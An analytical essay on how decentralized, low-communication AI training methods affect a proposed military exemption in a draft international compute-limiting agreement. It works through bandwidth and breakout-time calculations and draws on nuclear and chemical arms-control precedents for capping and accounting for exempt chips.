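A computer trains a model in steps. In each step it runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates a gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one for each parameter. When several sites share the work, each keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same correction, so the copies stay identical. No site can start the next step until it has the average, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

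At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient for a model with 10 billion parameters is 1.6 × 10^11 bits. Over a link of 100 megabits a second, sending it once takes

10^10 × 16 ÷ 10^8 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. In a 2024 run with a model of this size, a group of eight H100s computed each step in about 23 seconds. On the slower link, those chips would be idle nearly 99 percent of the time. Larger models are worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

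Companies that train across several data centers avoid the problem by paying for faster links. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart and got more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber could connect 23 very large sites for about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building them. A fleet at sea cannot be connected by fiber.

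### How training can manage with slow links

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which lets sites exchange updates much less often. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps, called local steps. Site m ends up with its own parameters, θ_m.
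3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference contains everything the site has learned since the last exchange.
4. The sites average their differences. For M sites, the average is Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m).
5. The sites use Δ to update the shared model, keeping some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again.

With 100 local steps, the sites exchange a hundredth as much data. In the example above, the chips would work for 38 minutes and then wait 27 minutes for the transfer, so they would be busy 59 percent of the time.

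Training this way loses some quality because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) measured this in *OpenDiLoCo* on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity was 10.52 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation, 10.76 with four sites exchanging every 125 steps, and 11.14 with exchanges every 500 steps.

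Developers have also made each exchange smaller by sending each number in 8 or 4 bits, or by sending only the largest changes. Each site saves the smaller changes and adds them to later updates. SparseLoCo, a method that combines these techniques, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each block. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every value at 32 bits. At 100 megabits a second, an update for the 10-billion-parameter model would take 22 seconds to send.

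Newer methods also reduce the waiting. The sites can send one part of the model at a time while they continue training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that also lets each site train at its own speed. A central computer collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A site that fails does not hold up the others. In a simulation with eight data centers, this method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

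The MIRI draft's test for treating linked machines as one cluster is a link speed of 25 gigabits per second, about 30 times what Google's simulated data centers needed to train together, so dispersed units could train a model without meeting it. They could still count as one cluster because they shared a workload, but inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing, which is harder than measuring link speed.

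### What developers have trained this way

The early runs were small. In 2024, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model at four sites in Canada, Finland and two US states, over links of 127 to 935 megabits a second. The sites alternated between training independently for about 67 minutes and exchanging updates for five minutes.

Later that year their company, Prime Intellect, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s. The run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold, although no group exceeded the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The model was weak for its size. Epoch AI rates it about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters and took about as much computation to train.

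*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) is much better evidence that the method works. Volunteers trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, averaging about 17, and they could join or leave at any time. Each trained separately for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, between exchanges. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the Strict Threshold. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so each participant's hardware would have been a covered cluster by itself.

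The table compares these runs with two models that companies trained in the ordinary way. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and random guessing would get about 25 percent of the answers right. Lidin and colleagues tested all five models that have a score in the table.

| Model | Where developers trained it | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 groups of chips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
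| Consilience | Several sites over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants at a time | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Orion-100B (trial) | Five data centers | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | No score |
| K2 | Central cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

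Covenant-72B roughly matches the two centrally trained models, although LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and the three models were trained on different data. After further training for conversation, it followed instructions better than K2 but did worse on school mathematics. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, says that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. That lag is somewhat reassuring, but the draft's thresholds are based on computation, and the volunteers used enough to be well into the range that needs the inspectors' approval.

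The link speeds reported for Covenant-72B look too low. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, and say that exchanging updates took 70 seconds on average. After 146-fold compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 billion bits, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits a second. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. The reported time would fit much better if the speeds were in megabytes a second, which would make the links eight times as fast. At the stated speeds the run would still have been possible, but the chips would have been idle for about a third of the time or more.

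In the same announcement, Douillard reports a training run for a 12-billion-parameter model across four sites in different parts of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run finished more than 20 times faster than ordinary methods would have over the same distance. Links of that speed are common between data centers but far faster than any a warship has at sea.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a run in which the company Macrocosmos split each copy of a 100-billion-parameter model across 16 single A100s. In all the other runs outside central clusters, each participant held a copy of the whole model, so the participant's memory limited the model's size. Macrocosmos stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so the run tested the system but did not produce a useful model. Training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. If the approach works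 in a full run, the memory limit that MIRI announced in April 2026, after publishing its draft, will no longer cap the size of model that small clusters can train together. But the chips must exchange data throughout every step, so they need good links all the time.

### How far this could scale

Epoch AI concluded in a December 2025 analysis that decentralized training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the largest models, but that developers using this method are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. At the time, the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest models. The largest active network could deliver 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about 300 times less than a leading data center. The computation used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for the largest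 models, so the gap would close in five or six years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts they will, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble an enormous number of chips.

It also estimates how much adding sites reduces efficiency. With DiLoCo, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduces efficiency by the same factor, 64 sites need 2.25 times as much computation as one site would for the same result, and 10,000 sites need about six times as much. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. The Google researchers' results are more favorable. Their method matched ordinary training with eight groups of chips on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and it did better relative to ordinary training as models grew. Nobody has published a similar test with hundreds of groups.

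Epoch AI's reassuring conclusion does not easily extend to a military exemption, because it concerns the largest models. Those took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train by late 2025, while the MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, its Strict Threshold. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer network for studying proteins, had enough computing power to perform 20 times that amount in 100 days (2 × 10^25 FLOP), though its mix of home computers would be poorly suited to training. Armed forces also don't need to recruit volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training at many sites under one coordinator from training by a community with nobody in charge. A navy would be the single coordinator of its own sites, so it could skip the checks that Covenant's organizers needed to catch participants who copied others' work or sent bad updates.

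Kryś and colleagues also stress that low-communication training changes where the chips can be without reducing how many a developer needs. A few ships training a model together would still have only the computing power of the chips on board. How much a whole fleet could do therefore depends mostly on the total cap.

### Units at sea

A ship's link is slower than the links used in any of these runs. The speeds on particular warships are mostly secret, but older military satellite links often give a ship a few megabits a second or less. Low-orbit services such as Starlink usually offer upload speeds in the tens of megabits a second. The table shows how long one unit would need to send one update for a 10-billion-parameter model, at an illustrative speed for each kind of link.

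| Link | Assumed upload speed | At 16 bits per parameter | Compressed as in Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older satellite link | 1 megabit a second | 44 hours | 36 minutes |
| Low-orbit satellite service | 20 megabits a second | 2.2 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| Fiber in port | 10 gigabits a second | 16 seconds | Under 1 second |

In peacetime, a surface ship with a good satellite link could probably take part in training if the updates were heavily compressed. The link would also have to carry the ship's ordinary traffic and the updates from other units. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested training over links of 100 to 200 megabits a second and found a clear trade-off between keeping the chips busy and getting a good model. The trade-off would be worse on a slower link.

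Radio silence is a bigger obstacle than low speed. If a ship exchanged updates every 38 minutes, as INTELLECT-1's groups did, it would have to break silence for about two minutes each time. A ship that kept silent for a week would take about 26,000 steps at INTELLECT-1's pace before it could send anything. Jaghouar and colleagues saw a clear loss of quality with 500 steps between exchanges. In the Google system, a group that returns after a long absence copies the current model from another group and continues training. A ship could do the same, but it would probably waste most of the work it did while silent. A submerged submarine could hardly take part.

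Training can tolerate frequent interruptions. The Google researchers simulated a run on 1.2 million chips in which some part of the system failed more than once a minute. Their method kept 88 percent of the computing time useful, compared with 58 percent for an ordinary method that can also work around failed chips. The quality of the model hardly changed. A forward base whose generator stops for a few hours would therefore not spoil a joint run, but the base might have trouble justifying the fuel, since 16 H100s at full load would use roughly 70 liters of diesel a day, before cooling.

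Mission load similarly limits when chips can train. A destroyer's chips can't train while they are analyzing sonar, but they could during quiet periods. In another of Google's experiments, the researchers added extra chips to a run for part of the time, as if borrowing them at night. Quadrupling the chips during those periods shortened the run by 38 percent with no clear loss of quality. This is a problem for drafters because chips with a real military job can still contribute to a training run when idle. However, the borrowed chips were in well-connected data centers and the operators knew when they would be free, while a ship's captain is much less certain of both the connection and the schedule.

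Mixed hardware is also manageable, at least when the chips are fairly similar. Google's researchers combined two generations of the company's chips, with the slowest groups running 18 percent behind the fastest, and then added more variation in speed. The model did about as well when the central computer waited briefly for the slower groups as when it waited for every group. When it did not wait at all, the average score on image tests fell from about 37 to 26. A fleet would have a much wider range of speeds, since one ship might carry a single H100 and another 16.

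Most small devices are not useful for this kind of training because each participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Training takes about 14 bytes per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes. A Shrike drone has 4 gigabytes, enough for a model of less than 300 million parameters, and its processor would take years to train even that on a useful amount of text. This supports exempting small guidance computers regardless of how many a state has. Drafters can concentrate on the ships, bases and larger aircraft that carry data center chips.

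### Units in port and chips in storage

Most of these obstacles disappear when a ship is in port. A pier can supply shore power and fiber, radio silence is unnecessary, and chips installed for sonar are mostly idle. Navies commonly plan for about a third of their ships to be deployed at any time, with the rest in maintenance, training or preparation. A joint training run would therefore be much more practical for the ships in port, which are the majority.

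The military case for exempting the chips is also weakest in port, where a ship can use a declared data center over a reliable link that no enemy is jamming. Drafters could reasonably apply stricter rules to ships in port than to ships at sea. For example, the rules could require crews in port either to switch off the larger AI servers except for maintenance and drills, or to let inspectors check them. Navies would object that crews need to practice on the systems they will fight with, and that a ship may have to leave at a few hours' notice. Those are good reasons to leave the chips aboard, but neither practicing nor leaving quickly requires connecting one ship's chips to another's, so navies might accept a limit on such links more easily.

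The draft's wording also creates a problem at naval bases, where 20 ships may be moored within a kilometer of each other. If the base counts as one place, ships that complied at sea would become a covered cluster when they returned to port. Counting each ship separately avoids this, but it treats ships in a harbor like ships an ocean apart, even though the nearby ships could work together far more easily. The agreement should therefore keep counting by ship and explicitly ban splitting AI training between ships.

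Spare chips should get no such allowance. A depot is a fixed building that may well have a fast connection, and the chips in it are not being used for analysis. A warehouse with 17 H100s exceeds the unit limit, so the agreement should treat it as a declared facility, as it would any other building with that many. Navies need some spares at sea, but these can count toward the limit of the ship that carries them.

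### Inference as part of training

The obstacles above apply mainly to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, which improves skills such as mathematics and programming. The model writes many answers to each problem, which is inference. A program then scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely.

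Inference, in which the model writes the answers it will learn from, can take up most of the chips' time. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token, so the chip runs well below its rated speed. This can make inference the slower step even though learning from an answer takes several times as many operations as writing it. Many systems also discard answers the model can't learn from, for instance when every attempt at a problem gets the same score.

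INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained in 2025, shows how far the two kinds of work can be separated. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 groups of chips helped train an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The groups that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. They could use a version of the model that was out of date, often by two to five steps, so they didn't have to wait for each update.

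Computers exempted for "inference only" could therefore still contribute to training. A ship's computers would do the same kind of computation whether they were generating answers for a training run elsewhere or answering the crew's questions. The ship would need to receive new parameters from time to time, but it would send back only text, at about 50,000 bits per thousand words, so a slow uplink would be enough. A long period without contact would leave it with a model too old to be useful for that run. Ships could also generate text for pretraining other models, which doesn't require the latest version.

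So far there is little evidence that training at many sites produces better models than training in a data center. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say the reason is unclear and may be unrelated to training at many sites. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

Drafters can make an exemption for inference harder to exploit by defining a training run to include the inference that generates its training data. The compute used to generate answers aboard a ship would then count toward the run's total, and the state would have to report it if the total passed 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could not easily verify this on the ship, but if the model is updated at a declared facility, they could ask where the training data came from. If the agreement exempted "inference" without this definition,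 they would have no grounds to ask.

### Why a cheat might prefer a building

A state trying to break the agreement secretly would probably find a hidden building easier to use than a fleet. The building would have steady power, fast links and chips reserved for training. A hundred H100s in one place would reach the Strict Threshold in 117 days, and MIRI's drafters think a site of that size is already difficult to find. Joint training at sea would become less efficient with each added ship, and hundreds of sailors would live near the evidence. Rivals would also be watching the ships for other reasons.

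This is a good argument against designing the whole exemption around the fear of training at sea. It is a weaker reason to be relaxed about the exemption, because it assumes that the state already has undeclared chips, which the rest of the agreement is meant to make hard to get by registering existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory. Exempt chips would be legal to buy in quantity, and foreign inspectors would seldom or never see them once they were aboard. For a state short of undeclared chips, the simplest misuse of an exempt fleet might be to move the chips from the ships to a building. Regular counts of the chips might prevent that, but restrictions on the ships' communications would not.

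In an open breakout, the state would no longer need secrecy and could bring its ships home and connect them. It would still have its declared data centers, with perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, so the fleet would add very little. The exempt chips would become important only if other states disabled those data centers. They would then be the state's largest remaining stock of computing power, already dispersed and held by its armed forces.

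## Capping the exempt total and keeping count of it

A limit on each ship does not limit the number of ships. Suppose a state has 300 exempt units, about as many as the US Navy has ships, and each carries the full 16 H100-equivalents. Together they hold 4,800. If the state takes the chips ashore and trains at 8-bit precision with 50 percent utilization, they perform

4,800 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 4.75 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

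At that rate they would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2.4 days, while a single ship would need two years. Packed eight to a server, the chips would weigh about 80 tonnes, which two large transport aircraft could carry. At full load they would draw about 3.4 megawatts before cooling.

The state could also leave the chips where they are and train over a network, though less efficiently. By Epoch AI's figures, each eightfold increase in the number of sites reduces efficiency by a factor of 1.5. Going from one site to three hundred is about 2.7 eightfold increases, so efficiency would fall by a factor of 1.5^2.7, or roughly three.

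| Training run | All chips in one place | 300 separate sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 days | 7 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 24 days | 74 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 244 days | 2 years |

The times for separate sites underestimate how long a fleet at sea would need, because they leave out slow links, radio silence, mixed hardware and the hours when the chips are busy with sonar. They also leave out memory limits. Rahman estimates that the largest model one exempt cluster could train has about 91 billion parameters. A run of 10^24 FLOP would give that model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the usual rule of thumb for efficient training. A run of 10^26 FLOP would give it 2,000 per parameter, or 180 trillion tokens in total, and most of that compute would be wasted. Chips gathered in one place could pool their memory and train a larger model.

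The estimate is more realistic for ships in port. If two-thirds of the fleet were tied up at piers with fiber connections, those 200 ships would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten days.

### A tiny share of the world's chips

The fleet's 4,800 H100-equivalents would be a tiny share of the world's supply. Epoch AI put the world stock at about 15.7 million in December 2025, and *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of that year. The fleet would have about one part in 4,400 of the higher figure. Its share is probably smaller now, since the stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's New Carlisle site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than 60 times as many as the fleet.

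The danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, whatever their share of the total. Scher and colleagues make this point about old chips that nobody has tracked. It also applies to exempt chips, since 4,800 chips train just as fast in a world with 20 million others, so a defense ministry could not use these numbers to show that a cap is pointless. The share matters only in an open breakout with the state's large data centers still running, and a cap on exempt chips is not meant to prevent that.

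### From breakout time to a cap

Under the same assumptions, one H100 would need about 11,700 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so 11,700 H100s would need about one day. The total cap is therefore 11,700 H100s divided by the shortest breakout time, in days, that other states will accept.

The IAEA has to make a similar judgment about nuclear material. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The agency estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for natural uranium. Under the agency's standard criteria, these times determine how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. Physics and engineering fix these times, but negotiators can set the equivalent time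 for chips by choosing the cap.

A breakout time of 180 days would suit the MIRI draft, in which states update their registers every 90 days. A state that began cheating just after one update would have to falsify the next one or reveal the missing chips, and other governments would still have 90 days to respond. A breakout time of 30 days would need much faster reports. The table applies both values to a navy with 300 ships, 100 of them deployed, and to one with 20 ships, 7 of them deployed, assuming in each case that the navy gets the whole cap.

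| | 30-day breakout | 180-day breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Total cap, in H100-equivalents | 390 | 65 |
| Large navy: ships that could carry the full 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Large navy: equal share for each deployed ship | 3.9 | 0.65 |
| Small navy: ships that could carry the full 16 | All 20 | 4 |
| Small navy: equal share for each deployed ship | 16 (the unit limit) | 9 |

The 30-day cap would barely affect the small navy. The large navy would have to either equip a few ships well or put about four H100s on each deployed ship. Four H100s can hold a 200-billion-parameter language model at 8 bits per parameter, with more than 100 gigabytes of memory left for sensor work. Under the 180-day cap, each deployed ship would get about as much compute as one of Systel's Warhorse servers provides, and the United States and China would almost certainly reject that cap.

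Deployed ships can share the cap only if ships that are not deployed leave their chips in monitored storage. Navies would object that a ship may have to sail at short notice, but a crew can carry a portable server aboard faster than it can load food and ammunition. The army and air force would also want a share of the cap. Five hundred vehicles, each with the computing power of half an H100, would use 250 of the 390 H100-equivalents allowed. Small guidance computers should stay outside the cap because they are of little use for training.

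The choice of danger level matters as much as that of breakout time. Scher and colleagues set the Strict Threshold below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly to allow for better algorithms. If negotiators measured breakout to 10^25 FLOP instead, both caps would be ten times as large, at 3,900 and 650, but better algorithms could use up that margin in about two years. A cap between 390 and 650 looks like a defensible compromise for now. Under it, a state would need 18 to 30 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and six to ten months to reach 10^25. Like the unit limit, the cap would have to fall if algorithms kept improving.

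### Precedents for a national ceiling

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model safeguards agreement whose paragraph 14 covers submarine fuel, separately lets a state ask the agency to exempt small quantities of nuclear material from safeguards. Paragraph 37 limits the total exempt in the country at any time to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium.

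The kilogram is a weighted figure, much like the H100-equivalent. A kilogram of uranium counts as 0.9 kilograms if it is enriched to 90 percent and as 0.0125 kilograms if it is enriched to 5 percent. The ceilings are stricter for material that is closer to use in a bomb. The plutonium ceiling of one kilogram is an eighth of a significant quantity, while the natural uranium ceiling of ten tonnes is a full significant quantity, which a state would need months to convert.

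Paragraph 14 sets no such ceiling on submarine fuel and only requires the state to report the total. Chips are much easier to misuse than fuel sealed inside a reactor, so an exemption for them needs a ceiling as well as a count.

A chip agreement could borrow two more rules from the nuclear system. Under paragraph 38, safeguards apply again to exempt material if a state processes or stores it together with safeguarded material. A similar rule would stop a navy from connecting exempt chips to a declared data center and still calling them exempt. In the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and its partners, European states also agreed to report the quantities, uses and locations of material exempted under the small-quantity rule. Navies could report how many exempt chips they have, but not where the chips are.

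The Chemical Weapons Convention has a national ceiling that covers military use. It bans chemical weapons but lets states keep small amounts of the most dangerous agents, such as nerve agents, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, which includes testing gas masks and detectors. WTO's *International export regulations and controls* gives the limit as one tonne in total at any time. The convention also limits a state to acquiring one tonne a year. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, a state must make these chemicals at a single small facility that it has approved, apart from small exceptions such as 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other site.

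One tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people, but it is tiny compared with the stocks that states once held for war. Russia alone declared about 40,000 tonnes. The one-tonne ceiling works because testing masks takes far less agent than fighting a chemical war. With chips, the amount needed for a legitimate military use can also be enough for a violation: a large navy could reasonably request a few hundred H100s, and that many could exceed the training limit within weeks.

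The yearly limit on acquisitions is worth copying because, under a limit on holdings alone, a navy could repeatedly report false losses and draw replacements. Limiting new chips to, for example, a quarter of the total cap each year would restrict how many it could gain this way. The MIRI draft already lets the Executive Council limit national chip production to prevent stockpiling.

Unlike paragraph 37, a cap on military chips would not cover civilian ones. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to firms and universities too, with no national total. Three hundred firms could hold as much compute as 300 ships, and a government could requisition the firms' chips. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once states have registered their clusters, and ask only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. If they are wrong, the military cap will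 miss most of the loose chips. States should at least have to estimate their civilian total, so that negotiators can see whether it needs a ceiling too.

### Fixed caps, caps by force size and equal caps for rivals

The breakout calculation supports the same fixed cap for every state, because 390 H100s gathered in one place reach the Strict Threshold in 30 days whether their owner has 300 ships or 20. The nuclear and chemical ceilings are also the same for every state, and the IAEA's Board of Governors may raise the nuclear amounts only if it raises them for all states. Under a fixed cap, a navy also gains nothing by exaggerating its size.

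Allies could combine their allowances, which is the main weakness of a fixed cap. At 390 H100-equivalents each, NATO's 32 members would have 12,480 in total, enough to reach the Strict Threshold in less than a day. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe dealt with a similar problem by allowing each of the two alliances 20,000 tanks, which its members divided among themselves. An AI agreement could also cap each alliance, but China has no alliance comparable to NATO, and the United States would resist sharing one allowance with 31 other countries.

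A cap based on force size would follow military need more closely, because every destroyer that hunts submarines needs its own chips. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, a partial precedent, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. But a cap based on force size would give the largest exemptions to the states best able to train a dangerous model. It would also reward navies for adding small vessels to their registers. A fixed ratio can also cause resentment. Many Japanese officers saw their country's ratio as a humiliation, and Japan renounced the treaty in 1934.

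The argument for giving rivals equal caps is mostly political. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union each 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so neither had to accept a lower limit or justify its needs. The United States and China would probably insist on equal caps for their exempt chips. Those caps would not settle how many exempt chips other countries may have.

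A workable combination might give the United States and China the same cap and all other states a lower common one. A navy of 20 ships with a cap of 100 H100-equivalents could have 5 per ship, while a navy of 300 ships with a cap of 390 could have 1.3. Smaller states would still object to two classes of membership, as many do to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their case would be weaker here because they could have more compute per ship. Allies would also have to promise to transfer allowance along with any chips they lend one another.

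### What the ledger has to record

The MIRI draft's register lists only covered chip clusters. It would leave out exempt chips, so capping their total requires a separate ledger.

Nuclear accounting divides a country into "material balance areas". The operator of each area records what comes in and goes out, and the state passes the changes on to the IAEA. The natural choice for chips is to treat all of a state's exempt units as one area. The navy could then move a server from one destroyer to another without reporting the move abroad. The IAEA already uses a "catch-all" area for small amounts of material scattered over many places in one country.

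The table sets out the main entries. The state would identify each chip by its serial number, type and score in H100-equivalents.

| Event | What the state records | Effect on the exempt total |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The chip leaves monitored storage for the armed forces | Rises on that day |
| Transfer within the force | Both units note it in the national records | None |
| Transfer to an ally | Sender and receiver both report it | Moves to the ally when it confirms receipt |
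| Refit | Old chips go to monitored storage and the navy draws new ones | Falls when the old chips arrive |
| Repair | The broken chip goes ashore and a replacement comes out | Stays the same if the two are exchanged |
| Combat loss | An immediate report, with evidence of what was aboard | Falls once the Technical Body accepts the loss |
| Capture | The losing state reports the serial numbers | Moves to the captor if it is a member |
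| Scrapping | A certificate of destruction | Falls when the chip enters monitored storage |

Transfers are harder to falsify when both sides report them. The IAEA matches each reported shipment of nuclear material against the receiver's report and asks about any that do not agree. If an American ship lent a server to a Japanese one, both governments would have to report the same serial numbers.

Repairs would be the most common source of trouble. If 5 percent of a navy's 390 H100s failed each year, it would have about 20 broken chips, and the draft counts each one as working until the Technical Body has certified its destruction. A navy at its cap therefore could not replace a chip that failed on a ship months from home. The navy could leave part of its allowance unused, or the agreement could let the ship seal the broken chip and count it separately until it comes ashore. Ships carry spares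 to replace failed chips, and these should count toward the cap from the day the navy draws them.

The ledger must also be updated quickly enough to enforce the cap. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state reports a change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, so a change on the first of the month can go unreported for about 60 days. Reporting that slow is acceptable if the breakout time is 180 days but useless if it is 30. A cap based on a 30-day breakout time would need weekly totals, which are easy to send if the whole force is treated as one area. The reports would also need some physical check against the hardware, since a state can send false totals.

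### A sunk ship and a certificate of destruction

Under the draft, chips that sink with a ship would go on counting as working chips, because nobody can certify that they were destroyed. If a navy with a cap of 390 lost five ships carrying 16 H100s each, those 80 chips would permanently use up about a fifth of its allowance.

The nuclear agreement has a better test: safeguards end when the IAEA determines that material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is no longer usable, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". A server in a wreck 3,000 meters down would normally meet the last condition. One in a shallow harbor might not, since divers could bring it up, although seawater would probably have ruined it. For doubtful cases, the drafter could adapt the IAEA's category of "retained waste", which covers material that a state still stores but cannot recover for the time being. Such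 material leaves the inventory but stays under safeguards. Similarly, a state could replace the chips in a shallow wreck at once, provided it reported any salvage.

False claims of loss are harder to deal with. The IAEA's glossary lists overstated decreases in inventory among the ways a state might conceal a diversion. Few governments could invent the loss of a large warship. When Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser Moskva in April 2022, the loss was public within a day. But a navy could exaggerate how many chips a lost ship was carrying, and a ledger that treats the whole force as one area would not reveal the exaggeration. One remedy is for the navy to deposit a sealed list of each ship's chips before the ship sails, to be opened only if the navy claims the ship was lost. Vehicles, aircraft and forward bases are a harder problem, because they are easier to lose unseen and armies lose many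 more of them.

The draft's ban on destroying chips without oversight also needs an exception for chips that an enemy is about to capture. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The crew destroyed what equipment and data they could on the way down, but did not finish. Under the draft, a crew that did the same to its AI chips would break the agreement. A better rule would permit destruction in an emergency and require a report afterwards listing the chips' serial numbers.

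If the captor is a member of the agreement, captured chips should count toward its total or go into a declared facility. It would have little reason to admit having them during a war, but captors often have reasons to publicize what they capture, as Ukraine has done by publishing analyses of Russian missiles. If a captor published the serial numbers of captured chips, that would confirm the owner's claim to have lost them.

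### How many chips may go missing

Nuclear inspectors compare the records with a physical count. The difference is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing count.

Suppose a navy starts the year with 370 H100s, draws 50 more, and records 40 as returned, scrapped or lost. Its ledger total is then 380. If the actual count is 377, three chips are unaccounted for.

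The IAEA expects some difference between the recorded and measured amounts of bulk material, because powders and liquids stick to pipes and every scale has some error. The expected uncertainty ranges from 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant to 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For countable items such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any discrepancy is a sign of a problem to investigate. Chips are countable, so the peacetime tolerance should be zero too. An honest navy will still make clerical errors, but it should be able to trace them.

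A tolerance makes sense only for losses that a state has reported but cannot prove. A fixed allowance equal to the unit limit of 16 H100-equivalents would be safer than a percentage. One percent of 390 H100s is about 4, but one percent of 4,800 is 48, which could reach the Strict Threshold in eight months. With the fixed allowance, the missing chips could do no more than a single exempt ship, even if every claim was false. Unproved losses beyond 16 would still count toward the cap.

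The allowance has to be a single total for all years. The IAEA adds up unaccounted material over successive periods because a state might divert a little at a time. If a navy lost five H100s a year without explanation, 50 would be missing after ten years, and those could also reach the Strict Threshold in about eight months. Old claims should stay on the list until new evidence settles them.

### What happens to the cap in wartime

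War would put the most pressure on the cap. Losses would be frequent and hard to prove, inspectors would have less access, and attacks on data centers would give armed forces a good reason to want more chips in the field. A government might also be most tempted to train a forbidden model during a war.

The Washington Naval Treaty let a member, after notifying the others, suspend most of its obligations for the duration of a war that it thought affected its naval defense. A similar clause would be risky for chips because a state could exploit it much faster. Building battleships in wartime took years to produce an advantage, while doubling a state's exempt chips from 390 to 780 would cut its breakout time to 15 days. Under the IAEA's more cautious model agreement, a state that decides unusual circumstances require longer limits on access must promptly arrange with the agency how inspectors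 can still do their work, and the material stays under safeguards.

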